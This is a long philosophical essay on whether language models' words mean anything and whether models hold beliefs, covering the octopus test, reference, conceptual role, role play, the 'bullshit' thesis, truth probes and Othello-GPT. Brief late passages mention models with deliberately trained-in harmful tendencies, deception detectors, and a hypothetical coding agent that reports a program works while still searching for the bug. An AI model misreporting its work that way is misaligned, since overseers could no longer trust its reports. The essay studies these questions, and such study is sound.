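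They told the story to support a general argument. They use "form" to mean the marks or sounds of a language, which are all that the octopus gets. They use "meaning" to mean the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to convey, which usually concerns something outside language, such as a coconut. Their premise is that nobody can learn this relation from the forms alone, because the forms are only one side of it. They conclude that a model trained only on text can't learn what the text means, however much text there is.

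The story also includes a prediction that the castaway will eventually catch the octopus out, which has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. Apparently one can learn a great deal about ropes and sticks from the way people write about them. But the premise does not depend on the prediction. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, the castaways may never notice the switch, and it still seems natural to say that the messages mean nothing to the octopus.

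A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), where "stochastic" means involving chance. They claimed that a language model strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. Millière and Buckner note that the main concern was meaning, not rote memory. People often take "parrot" as an accusation of copying and reply by showing that models write new sentences, which doesn't address that concern.

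Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call what readers add to a text "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They accept that some impressions of a mind behind the text could be correct. People also see faces that are really there, so the tendency explains why readers would find meaning in a meaningless text but gives no reason to think that a particular text is meaningless.

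### How a name gets from a person to a model

The octopus's words seem to lack meaning because it has had no contact with coconuts. But people talk all the time about things they have had no contact with and often know almost nothing about.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) begin *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* by comparing an ant trail with a text message. Ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants' trail isn't about anybody, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. His message is also false, because Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

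Suppose that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read one short, mistaken article, and that everything he believes about Peano comes from it. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. Since the message is plainly false, something other than Luke's beliefs must connect the name to Peano. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that the connection is the history of the name, which in this case runs roughly as follows:

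1. In 1858 a couple in northern Italy name their baby Giuseppe Peano. Kripke called such an event a baptism.
2. Neighbours, and later other mathematicians, pick up the name from people who already use it for him.
3. Authors who learned it from them write about him in textbooks, and other people write articles based on the textbooks.
4. One careless writer types "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete".
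5. Luke reads the sentence and uses the name himself.

A language model would be in Luke's position if its training text included the careless sentence and it later produced the same false claim. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the sceptic has misdescribed the model's input. The model received words that people had used to refer to things, not bare shapes, and a word's history counts even if the user, like Luke, can't trace it.

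The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave similar examples for ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them calls an elm a beech, they are wrong, because their word refers to whatever the experts count as beeches. Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have believed the same things about what they called "water" while talking about different liquids.

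On this view, called externalism, the important question about a model is whether it belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen leave that open, but they describe Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and somehow learns to send sensible messages. Most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano, so isolation need not stop words from referring. But Izzy is human, and a model may differ from him in other ways that matter.

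Under externalism, the octopus's word "coconut" may refer to coconuts even though the octopus has no idea what they are. It picked up the word from the castaways, whose use of it has a history that leads back to coconuts. Bender and Koller could accept this, since they were arguing about what a system can learn, and a word can refer to something its user has learned almost nothing about. If externalism is right, a model's words can be about the world fairly easily, but this tells us little about whether the model understands them.

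### Does borrowing a name require an intention?

Kripke's account requires a speaker who borrows a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, his use of it doesn't refer to the emperor. The philosopher Gary Ostertag and others object that a language model may have no intentions, in which case it can't borrow names.

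Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Kripke's condition can't demand much. Small children use names successfully without any thoughts about reference or communities of speakers, so it requires at most an implicit readiness to use names as others do. Millière and Buckner describe three further replies. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention Kripke requires. Developers build the model to continue text as people would, so it tends to use names for the same things people do, which is what the condition was meant to ensure. Jessica Pepp drops the condition. She uses the examples of children and people who refer to things involuntarily to argue that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass a name on. Emma Borg argues that a model's words get their standard meanings through deference to the community that uses them, even though the model lacks the original intentionality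 that agency or conscious understanding would need.

Koch's reply handles the aardvark case well, because the condition is meant to exclude speakers who break with earlier use. Pepp's reply makes reference so easy that a real parrot might refer to someone by repeating a name it had overheard. Pepp may be right, but then a system could be a stochastic parrot and still use words that refer.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, rejects the idea of inherited meaning. He describes someone copying Egyptian hieroglyphs that they can't read. An Egyptologist may find a message in the copy, but the copyist has not said anything. He also imagines a model trained on text that is grammatical but meaningless. It would produce fluent nonsense by the same process that real models use, so he concludes that the process has nothing to do with meaning.

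An externalist can agree about the nonsense, since meaningless text has no history of reference to pass on. But the example shows that inherited meaning depends on where the text came from, not on what the model does with it. Anyone who thinks meaning should make a difference inside the machine will therefore find inherited meaning insufficient.

### Names that nobody has used before

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald accept that models inherit their meaning. Their 2024 paper "Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?" discusses a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that a model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. On this view, its output is meaningful only derivatively, because the meaning comes from the people who wrote the training text.

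Models also coin names, which is a difficulty for those who compare them to libraries. Suppose a model draws a house out of slashes and dashes and calls its crooked chimney Old Bertram. Nobody had used the name for that chimney before, because the chimney did not exist until the model drew it. If "Old Bertram" refers to the chimney, the history of the name seems to start with the model, but a library can't name anything itself.

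Millière and Buckner report two responses to this problem. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model has beliefs and intentions, including the intention to name a chimney, if ascribing them gives the best explanation of its behaviour. The model would then be something of a librarian, though whether one can ascribe intentions so freely is a separate dispute. Pepp proposes that a model might have a capacity more basic than intention, the capacity to have a particular object in mind, which it might get from processing its own drawing. The baptism need not depend on a user accepting the name, because a program could pass the drawing to a second model, which then answers questions about Old Bertram before any person has seen the drawing. The new names are therefore a problem for anyone who traces all of a model's meaning back to its training text.

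### Meaning as a word's place among other words

All these arguments assume that words need a link to things to have meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill deny that reference matters so much. The term "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, though no such machines exist. Piantadosi and Hill think a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, which is its connections with other concepts. Someone who understands "perpetual motion machine" knows that such a machine would run forever without fuel and that physics rules it out. People's writing contains plenty of evidence about such connections, so a model could learn them from text.

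The computer scientist Christopher Manning, quoted critically in Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, gives an example more favourable to language models. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, has learned part of the word's meaning. Manning concludes that models learn meanings in the same way. Durt replies that the explanation works because the listener already knows what oboes and India are. Someone who knew "shehnai" only through its relations to other words, and knew none of those words either, would be in the same position as a learner who had only Harnad's dictionary.

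Conceptual role also can't determine everything that words are about. Before chemistry, "water" had the same connections with other words on Earth and Twin Earth, but it referred to different liquids. Millière and Buckner raise further problems. If a word's meaning depends on all its connections, changing any of them could alter the meaning of every word in the system. It is also hard to derive the conditions under which a sentence is true from connections between symbols. And statistical connections may not be the right kind. "Thunder" and "lightning" often occur together, but that alone doesn't establish which follows from the other. Ned Block's version of the theory, which Piantadosi and Hill draw on, also included connections to the senses and to action that a text-only model doesn't have in any ordinary way.

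Conceptual role fits what models seem to be good at. It plausibly explains part of what someone knows when they know a word like "justice", but it doesn't explain well how "coconut" comes to be about coconuts.

### Wittgenstein's builders

Ludwig Wittgenstein held that, in most cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. In one of his examples, a builder calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant brings the right piece. He called such activities, together with the words used in them, language games.

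Both sides of the debate have claimed Wittgenstein. If meaning is use, we don't need to look behind the words for something hidden that people have and machines lack. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, describes how the philosopher Fintan Mallory draws on Wittgenstein's rejection of inner meanings to explain how models can handle language coherently without understanding it as people do. Linguists had their own version of the idea. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." A supporter of the machines could add that chatbots also use words to answer questions and correct drafts, and that people act on the results.

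Durt thinks Firth's followers mistake a small part of a word's use for the whole. He separates co-text, the words around a word, from context, which includes the situation and what the people in it are doing. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and the surrounding text may not show which. Babies make some sense of what people around them are doing before they know any words, and Durt holds that they learn words from this understanding. Language models have only co-text. He still rejects the parrot comparison, because the patterns in co-text come from people who were using the words in context, and calculating with those patterns can make up for the missing context remarkably well.

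Fenoglio's objection would apply however well a model performed. When a person asserts something, others can challenge it, and the speaker then has to defend it or take it back. People can assess a model's output too, but the model hasn't committed itself to anything. He thinks this depends on having a standing in the practice rather than on ability, so no test result could change it. He leaves open whether future institutions might give machines that standing.

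That account may explain why we can't hold a chatbot to its word, but it is less convincing about meaning. A three-year-old who says the dog is in the garden has said something about the dog, even though nobody holds her responsible for much yet.

### Training that rewards true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show that a model's inner states can be about the world without borrowing their meaning from an interpreter. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. One is linking a word to sensory images, which was Harnad's solution, and another is linking it to other words. Both connect one representation with another. They think the kind that matters is referential grounding, which connects a representation with the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the kind that matters but holds that they have not solved the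 problem.

Their solution relies on the idea of function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because evolution preserved hearts for pumping blood. In the same way, a state inside a system represents something if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carried that information. This account allows for mistakes. If a frog has a brain cell whose function is to detect flies, and a passing bee sets it off, the cell has misrepresented the bee as a fly.

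A text-trained model gets its information indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Most of us also know about enriched uranium only from other people's words, and our thoughts are still about uranium. Unlike the model, though, we have encountered many other things ourselves. In a Brains Blog post looking back at their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on others is a substantial difference.

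The harder task is to show that training selects states for tracking the world and not just the text. Suppose that many web pages wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia. When a model is trained to predict text, "Sydney" is the right answer wherever the writer made that mistake. In post-training for factual accuracy, people mark "Canberra" up and "Sydney" down every time, because Canberra is the capital. This strengthens whatever inner states push the model towards "Canberra". Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that those states then have the function of tracking which city is the capital, and that they sometimes fail at it if the model still sometimes answers "Sydney". More tentatively, they argue that text prediction alone can select states for tracking the world in limited domains such as board games, where the moves follow strict rules.

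The weak point is the human raters, who can reward only what they believe to be true. One could therefore also say that the states have the function of tracking the raters' beliefs. This hardly matters for capital cities, where raters can look up the answer, but it matters much more for advice. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training for helpfulness also ties a model to the world, since a helpful answer has to work. But a rater who compares two replies to a lonely, unemployed man usually never learns whether either would have worked, so this training may well select for sounding helpful. Where automatic checks are possible, they tie a model to the facts better, since they can test, for example, whether a computer program runs.

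Because the account depends on history, it has the strange implication that two networks with identical weights can differ in whether their states represent anything. Suppose an untrained network's weights happened to match those of a fully trained model. It would answer every question as the trained model does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say that its states would represent nothing until further training gave them a function. Someone using the two networks couldn't tell them apart and would get equally good answers from both, so this kind of aboutness isn't what makes an answer useful. They also don't offer the account as a theory of understanding. One reader of their post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree, since they say that a system can have states with content and no mind at all.

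### What cameras and robots add

If training history determines whether a model's states are about the world, the model doesn't need a camera or a body, and having one isn't enough. A camera gives the model another stream of numbers, but training must still select states because they track the things in front of the lens and not just patterns of pixels. Connecting a language model to a robot adds little if the model only translates spoken orders into commands that another system carries out.

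Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained on recordings of people's sensations and movements in daily life. Such a model would never have touched anything itself, but its data would contain far more about the world's structure than written descriptions do. They treat the difference between this model and one trained on text as a matter of degree.

Newer robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, learn from images, language and records of their own position and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in their post that training now selects at least some inner states because they help the robot bring about a particular result. If the training rewards a robot for putting a cup on a shelf, the robot gets the reward only if the cup ends up there, whatever any rater believes. Such a robot could play the assistant in Wittgenstein's building game and fetch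 the slab.

This would connect "slab" and "cup" to the world more firmly than text can, but it would do much less for "uranium" and even less for "loneliness". Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that the content of a machine's states may not match human concepts at all. A state that is active whenever people write about friendship might track something that was useful in training but for which humans have no word.

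## Does a model believe what it says?

GPT-4o told the unemployed man that his fitness and savings were "a solid foundation to build on". Those words may well be about his savings, but a sentence can be about something without anyone asserting it. A phrasebook contains the sentence "My luggage is lost", though no one is claiming to have lost any luggage. Conversely, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe someone who knows no French but pronounces French sentences phonetically. It is debatable whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them, but the person certainly has beliefs.

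Philosophers call belief, desire and intention propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false. You can believe that it will rain, fear that it will, or suppose it will to work out whether the match would go ahead. So a model could represent rain in some way without believing that it will rain.

### The intentional stance

Most opponents of a chess computer predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then asking what a sensible player would do. They could also trace the currents in its circuits or study its program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the first method the intentional stance. He held that if it reliably predicts what a system does, the system really has beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires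 is to behave in ways best explained by ascribing them.

On this view, not everything has beliefs. Dennett considered the claim that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The claim correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that.

On this view, beliefs and desires depend on each other. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that roughly equates believing something with being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. For example, taking an umbrella is evidence that you expect rain only if you want to stay dry.

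It is hard to infer what a chatbot believes from its behaviour. We know roughly what a dog wants, so if it heads for the kitchen we can guess where it thinks the food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers don't agree on what a chatbot wants, if anything, and that talking is all it does. When it says one thing and later contradicts it, there is no other behaviour to show which statement it believed.

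### From answering a question to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that the matter is much simpler. They start from what any user can observe, and argue roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Asked for the capital of France, it tells you that it is Paris.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about that topic.
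3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
5. Anything with intentions has goals, and anything that can choose actions and answers to suit them can reason.

*Conclusion:* ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans.

They offer the behaviour as evidence of a mind and don't claim that a mind consists of such behaviour, so Blockhead and the Chinese Room don't refute them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we suspect him, even though he could be innocent. A sceptic has to name something that models lack and show that minds need it.

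A critic can challenge the argument at several points. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have. If they are right, ChatGPT has not told anyone anything, and the first premise is false.

Another critic might accept that a model answers questions but deny that it knows the answers. Cappelen and Dever reply that teachers infer knowledge from correct answers whenever they set a test. They add that without knowledge, a long run of correct answers would look like an unexplained fluke. The second reply is weak, because a pocket calculator's correct answers are no fluke, and we can explain them without saying it believes that seven eights are fifty-six. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the related point that carrying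 information isn't enough for belief, and that even in creatures with beliefs, not every representation is a belief.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Cappelen and Dever defend it by arguing that people are superb at detecting minds, and they would put our success rate well over 99 per cent. They say we make more mistakes about whether a bird is a robin than about whether it has a mind. ELIZA, the simple 1960s chatbot, is an awkward case for this claim, but they think people saw through it quickly. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was talking to a program typed "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

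Jones and Bergen's results are less reassuring, because their interrogators picked ELIZA over a real person in 17 per cent of games even after fifteen minutes. Freire and colleagues add that users aren't necessarily right about a chatbot just because it stays convincing, since a better performance could produce a stronger illusion.

The 99 per cent figure is also a problem because it comes from everyday cases involving neighbours and refrigerators, where until recently anything that could hold a long conversation was a person. Developers have since trained machines on human writing, so the machines produce the signs by which we recognise a mind. Similarly, Jones's knife is weaker evidence of murder if a film crew is working in the building. Cappelen and Dever give a reason to take the possibility of machine belief seriously, but their observation is weaker evidence for it than they suggest.

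### Representing the world and wanting something from it

Goldstein and Levinstein go about it the other way. They take existing theories of mind and check what each demands. First they ask whether models have inner states that represent the world, and find five conditions in the literature:

- The states carry information about the world.
- They cause the system's behaviour.
- They support something like ordinary reasoning. When GPT-4 judged whether a makeshift object counted as a mop, its physical form and how someone used it mattered more than why someone had made it, as they do for people.
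- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent. After seeing a few reds paired with numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could work out the codes for blues.
- A selective process, such as evolution or training, produced them.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet all five. The evidence for the first two comes mainly from experiments that read and alter a model's internal activity. The mop result is weaker than the rest because it is based only on the model's answers.

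To count as a belief, a representation has to guide action together with desires. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think that lacking a body rules this out. Someone who could act only by typing could still want things, and some models now control robot arms. They also cite experiments in which models played bargaining games, including one where a player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT offered more in this game if it had previously played the recipient.

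Coding agents are better evidence. These are systems in which a language model works through a long task with tools. An agent may write a plan, edit several files, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that it wants the program to work and believes that the bug is in a particular file. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications:

- The user sets the goal. This seems the least serious, since an employee can also want to finish a job that someone else assigned.
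- Agents forget everything between sessions. That limits how long a belief lasts, but a person with severe amnesia still believes things for a few minutes. Some products now keep notes from one session to the next.
- Training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all push on the agent's behaviour, and they may add up to a patchwork with no single set of desires behind it.

The patchwork worry leads to the threat of instability, which they consider potentially the most serious. A small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer. If a man tells you on Monday that his savings will last and on Tuesday, when you phrase the question differently, that they won't, you start to doubt that he has a view.

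Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways a language model could still have beliefs. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that the one playing chess with you wants to win and has no interest in the poem you requested yesterday. In that case, we should ask what the agent in a particular conversation believes, not what GPT-4o believes. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the different answers. The model would then have beliefs, but its answers would often not express them. This second suggestion is hard to test, because almost any answer might please somebody. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but *AI Wellbeing* argues that, on almost every theory it considers, agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires.

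### Beliefs without a mind

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes studying what models represent and aim at by looking for "generalized propositional attitudes". These play some of the roles of beliefs and desires but don't require a mind, so researchers can look for them without first deciding whether models have minds. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

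Chalmers wants to identify whole attitudes because lists of active concepts can mislead. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If a system represents that a bank often refuses loans to some group, it matters a great deal whether this is a belief or a goal.

He also has a sensible answer to people who say that models are too unreliable to believe anything. If a model consistently gives the same answer to a question, that suggests it has a belief, whether true or false. If the answer changes with the wording, the model seems to make different judgments at different times. On this account, a model can have a settled view about the capital of France but none about how a stranger should solve his personal problems.

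In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls the things we chat with "quasi-agents" that have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". He ties each quasi-agent to the memory of a particular conversation rather than to the whole network, much as Goldstein and Levinstein do in their first suggestion.

This approach doesn't settle whether GPT-4o believed its advice in the way that a friend would, because its notion of belief is broad enough to cover a thermostat. Chalmers accepts this. He thinks that there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which one is real are at least partly about words. The generalized notion may be all that anyone needs to predict what a system will do.

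### A part in a play

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds explain the instability differently. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Training on human writing enables the network to continue the words of almost any kind of speaker, and the instructions at the start of a conversation specify which kind. An actor who says on stage that he has murdered the king doesn't believe it. The comparison is limited, though, because no one with a life and opinions of their own is playing the chatbot's character.

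They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the questions, and then reveals the object. But if you regenerate its last reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. It had never settled on one, so "I'm thinking of an object" did not report anything. Newer models can first write their choice in a reasoning trace, and if the trace stays available for the rest of the game, the statement can be true.

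The theory explains why a chatbot can be cheerful with one user and gloomy with another. It also explains some stable mistakes. A model whose training text stops in 2021 may name the 2018 football champions as the current ones, which is what a well-informed person in 2021 would have said.

Playing a part does not clearly rule out belief. A model playing a programmer writes real programs and has to keep track of the actual files to do so, whereas an actor playing a surgeon doesn't operate on anyone. Post-training gives most commercial chatbots one main character that they play in nearly every conversation. If that character's statements and actions fit together well enough, an interpretationist will say that the character has beliefs, even if the underlying network has none.

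Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, describes chatbot talk as make-believe. A fictionalist can say that users pretend the machine is telling them things, and that pretending makes conversation easier. That may describe how some people treat a chatbot, but it can't settle whether the chatbot believes anything.

### Is it bullshit?

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater gave a blunter account in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it has the right effect, whereas a liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance to seem patriotic.

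Hicks and his co-authors distinguish soft bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for truth, from hard bullshit, in which the speaker also tries to mislead people about his aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to write convincing text, not to report facts. They object to calling its false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the model normally perceives things correctly and occasionally makes mistakes, whereas they think it produces true and false statements in the same way.

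A useful test of whether a model is indifferent to truth is whether its training favours true statements over false ones that sound just as good. Indifference has to mean more than not caring, because a pocket calculator doesn't care either, and its answers aren't bullshit, since its makers designed it to get sums right.

Training a model only to predict text often doesn't make it say what is true, because this training also rewards repeating people's mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model may still keep track of what is true to help it predict text.

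Post-training for factual accuracy, as in the Canberra and Sydney example, is a more direct problem for the bullshit thesis. A system whose training has repeatedly strengthened whatever produces true answers is not indifferent to truth in the way the orator is.

How much this helps depends on the marking. Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns one mark, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing earns *p* on average and honesty earns nothing. Even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right pays, so the training encourages confident guesses although every mark depends on the truth. If a wrong answer costs a mark, the average becomes

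*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

and guessing pays only when *p* is above one half.

Advice usually gets no such marking. A rater who liked "a solid foundation to build on" would have liked it whether the man's savings would last a month or ten years. The bullshit thesis therefore fits this kind of encouragement fairly well, but badly where training included checking the answers against the facts, for example by running the programs a model writes.

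### Trying to measure belief

Economists can find out how sure someone is by paying them for accurate forecasts. Suppose you announce a probability *x* that it will rain. Under one standard scheme, you receive 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of rain can expect 79 cents by saying 70 per cent, but only 75 cents by saying 50 and 70 cents by saying 100, so an honest answer earns the most on average. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can offer a language model this deal but can't pay it, and that the model might not care about money anyway.

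They suggest looking inside the model instead. The aim is to find an internal marker that tags statements as true or false, or as more and less likely, and that the model uses to decide what to write. They set four conditions, each of which a marker can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The marker should mostly be right on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** If it tags "Paris is in France" as true, it should tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the tag.
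- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the marker should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it. If researchers push the tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become worse at advising someone who is going out in the rain.

A method can label statements accurately without detecting truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to tell whether a statement was true. The probes did very well, but none of the test sentences contained a "not". Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is about chance, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had apparently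 learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, perhaps a resemblance to the plain statements in an encyclopedia. A second method, which searched for coherence rather than accuracy, also proved fragile.

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark went further by testing whether the model uses the supposed truth marker. They altered the marker to see whether the model's true-or-false judgments changed. But they also found that the marker could differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities, which is mild evidence against one marker that works the same way for all statements. None of this shows that models have no beliefs, since a probe can fail because it is badly designed, and a model might track truth piecemeal rather than with a single marker.

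It is no easier to tell how strongly a model believes something. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whose work Millière and Buckner describe, argue that all three main ways of measuring a model's confidence are unreliable. One way is to ask the model how sure it is, but it generates its answer partly by chance, as it does its other text.

You can also ask the same question many times and count how often you get the same answer. But this depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. Suppose the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 60 per cent and "Sydney" 40. At the standard temperature of 1, the model outputs "Canberra" 60 per cent of the time. The figure is 69 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 55 per cent at 2 and 100 per cent at 0. The same network could therefore seem anything from nearly undecided to certain.

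The remaining method is to read the probabilities directly. But these are probabilities of tokens, and the belief is supposed to be about Australia. A model might divide its probability between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which all express the same belief. It might also give "Sydney" a high probability because people often mistake it for the capital. Keeling and Street think there is no good way to get from the probabilities of tokens to the probability the model assigns to Canberra being the capital.

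Newer methods don't need sentences already marked true or false. Goldstein and Levinstein describe "activation oracles", which Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported in December 2025. These are language models trained to take a network's internal activity as input and answer ordinary questions about it. They work on material quite unlike their training examples, and have detected harmful tendencies that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. This is a real advance over probes that can fail when a sentence contains "not". But detecting a tendency doesn't establish a belief, and Millière and Buckner still find in their 2026 survey that current methods fall short of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions.

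To test a deception detector, researchers also need cases in which they already know what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that conversation may mostly be the wrong place to look for clear cases, and that systems that take actions could be more informative. If a coding agent reports that a program works but keeps searching for the bug, researchers can at least compare its statement with its behavior.

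## What do the inner workings of models show?

LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the imaginary programs that predict how far things fall, could give the same answers to a hundred questions. Reading their code would be the quickest way to find out which one stores figures and which one calculates. A language model has no such code to read, because training set its weights. But researchers can record every number in the network as it runs, change any of them, and run it again. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. Its main tools are probes, like those Azaria and Mitchell trained to detect truth, and interventions, in which researchers alter the network's activity to see whether its behaviour changes.

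The results matter most to people who think, like Dr Decode, that understanding requires the right inner model. People who think understanding is an ability can still use them to predict how a model will do on new questions. The results are of little use for judging the other requirements. No one knows which patterns of activity, if any, go with conscious experience. Researchers can't infer a network's causal history from its weights either, since two networks with identical weights can have different pasts. And Searle would call anything researchers found in a network one more arrangement of symbols.

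### Keys, cabinets and what counts as a representation

A model should continue the sentence "The keys to the old cabinet" with "are", because the subject is "keys", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. To get this right regularly, the model needs some inner state that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose researchers think they have found this state.

The state has to carry the information. To test this, researchers can record the network's activity on thousands of sentences and train a probe to predict from it whether the subject is singular. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activity carries that information. This is a weak requirement, though, because the activity probably also carries information about how long the last word was, which may not affect anything the model writes.

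The model also has to use the state. To test this, researchers switch the state from plural to singular, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model now writes "is".

Many philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose the word "cabinet" pushes the state towards singular, and the model writes "The keys to the old cabinet is". Whether the state misrepresented the subject or correctly represented the nearest noun depends on what the state is for. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe two ways to meet this condition. The easier way requires only that other people can judge the model's use of a concept correct or incorrect. The other is the account that Coelho Mollo and Millière applied to capital cities. On that account, the state's function is to track the subject, because training kept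 the state for helping the model choose the right verb, which depends on the subject.

Probes and interventions can test whether a model's internal state carries information and whether the model uses it. To determine whether that state can misrepresent something, we also need a theory of what determines its function, which no experiment on the trained network will provide.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

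In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly give a disc's current colour, which may have changed several times since a player put it down.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as E3, D3, C5. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. It had not simply memorised games. Another copy, trained without any game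 that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. Simple probes, which can only add up weighted activity, got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong. More flexible probes got 1.7 per cent wrong. A flexible probe is itself a small neural network, so it might have worked out the board from traces of the moves. But the same kind of probe got about 25 per cent wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so most of the information came from what Othello-GPT had learned.

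To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and edited the network's activity so that the probe's output showed one square differently, for instance as black instead of white. They then compared the network's resulting predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. On average it got 0.12 moves wrong per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. If the edit had made no difference, the figure would have been 2.68. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have copied its answers for those boards from its training games.

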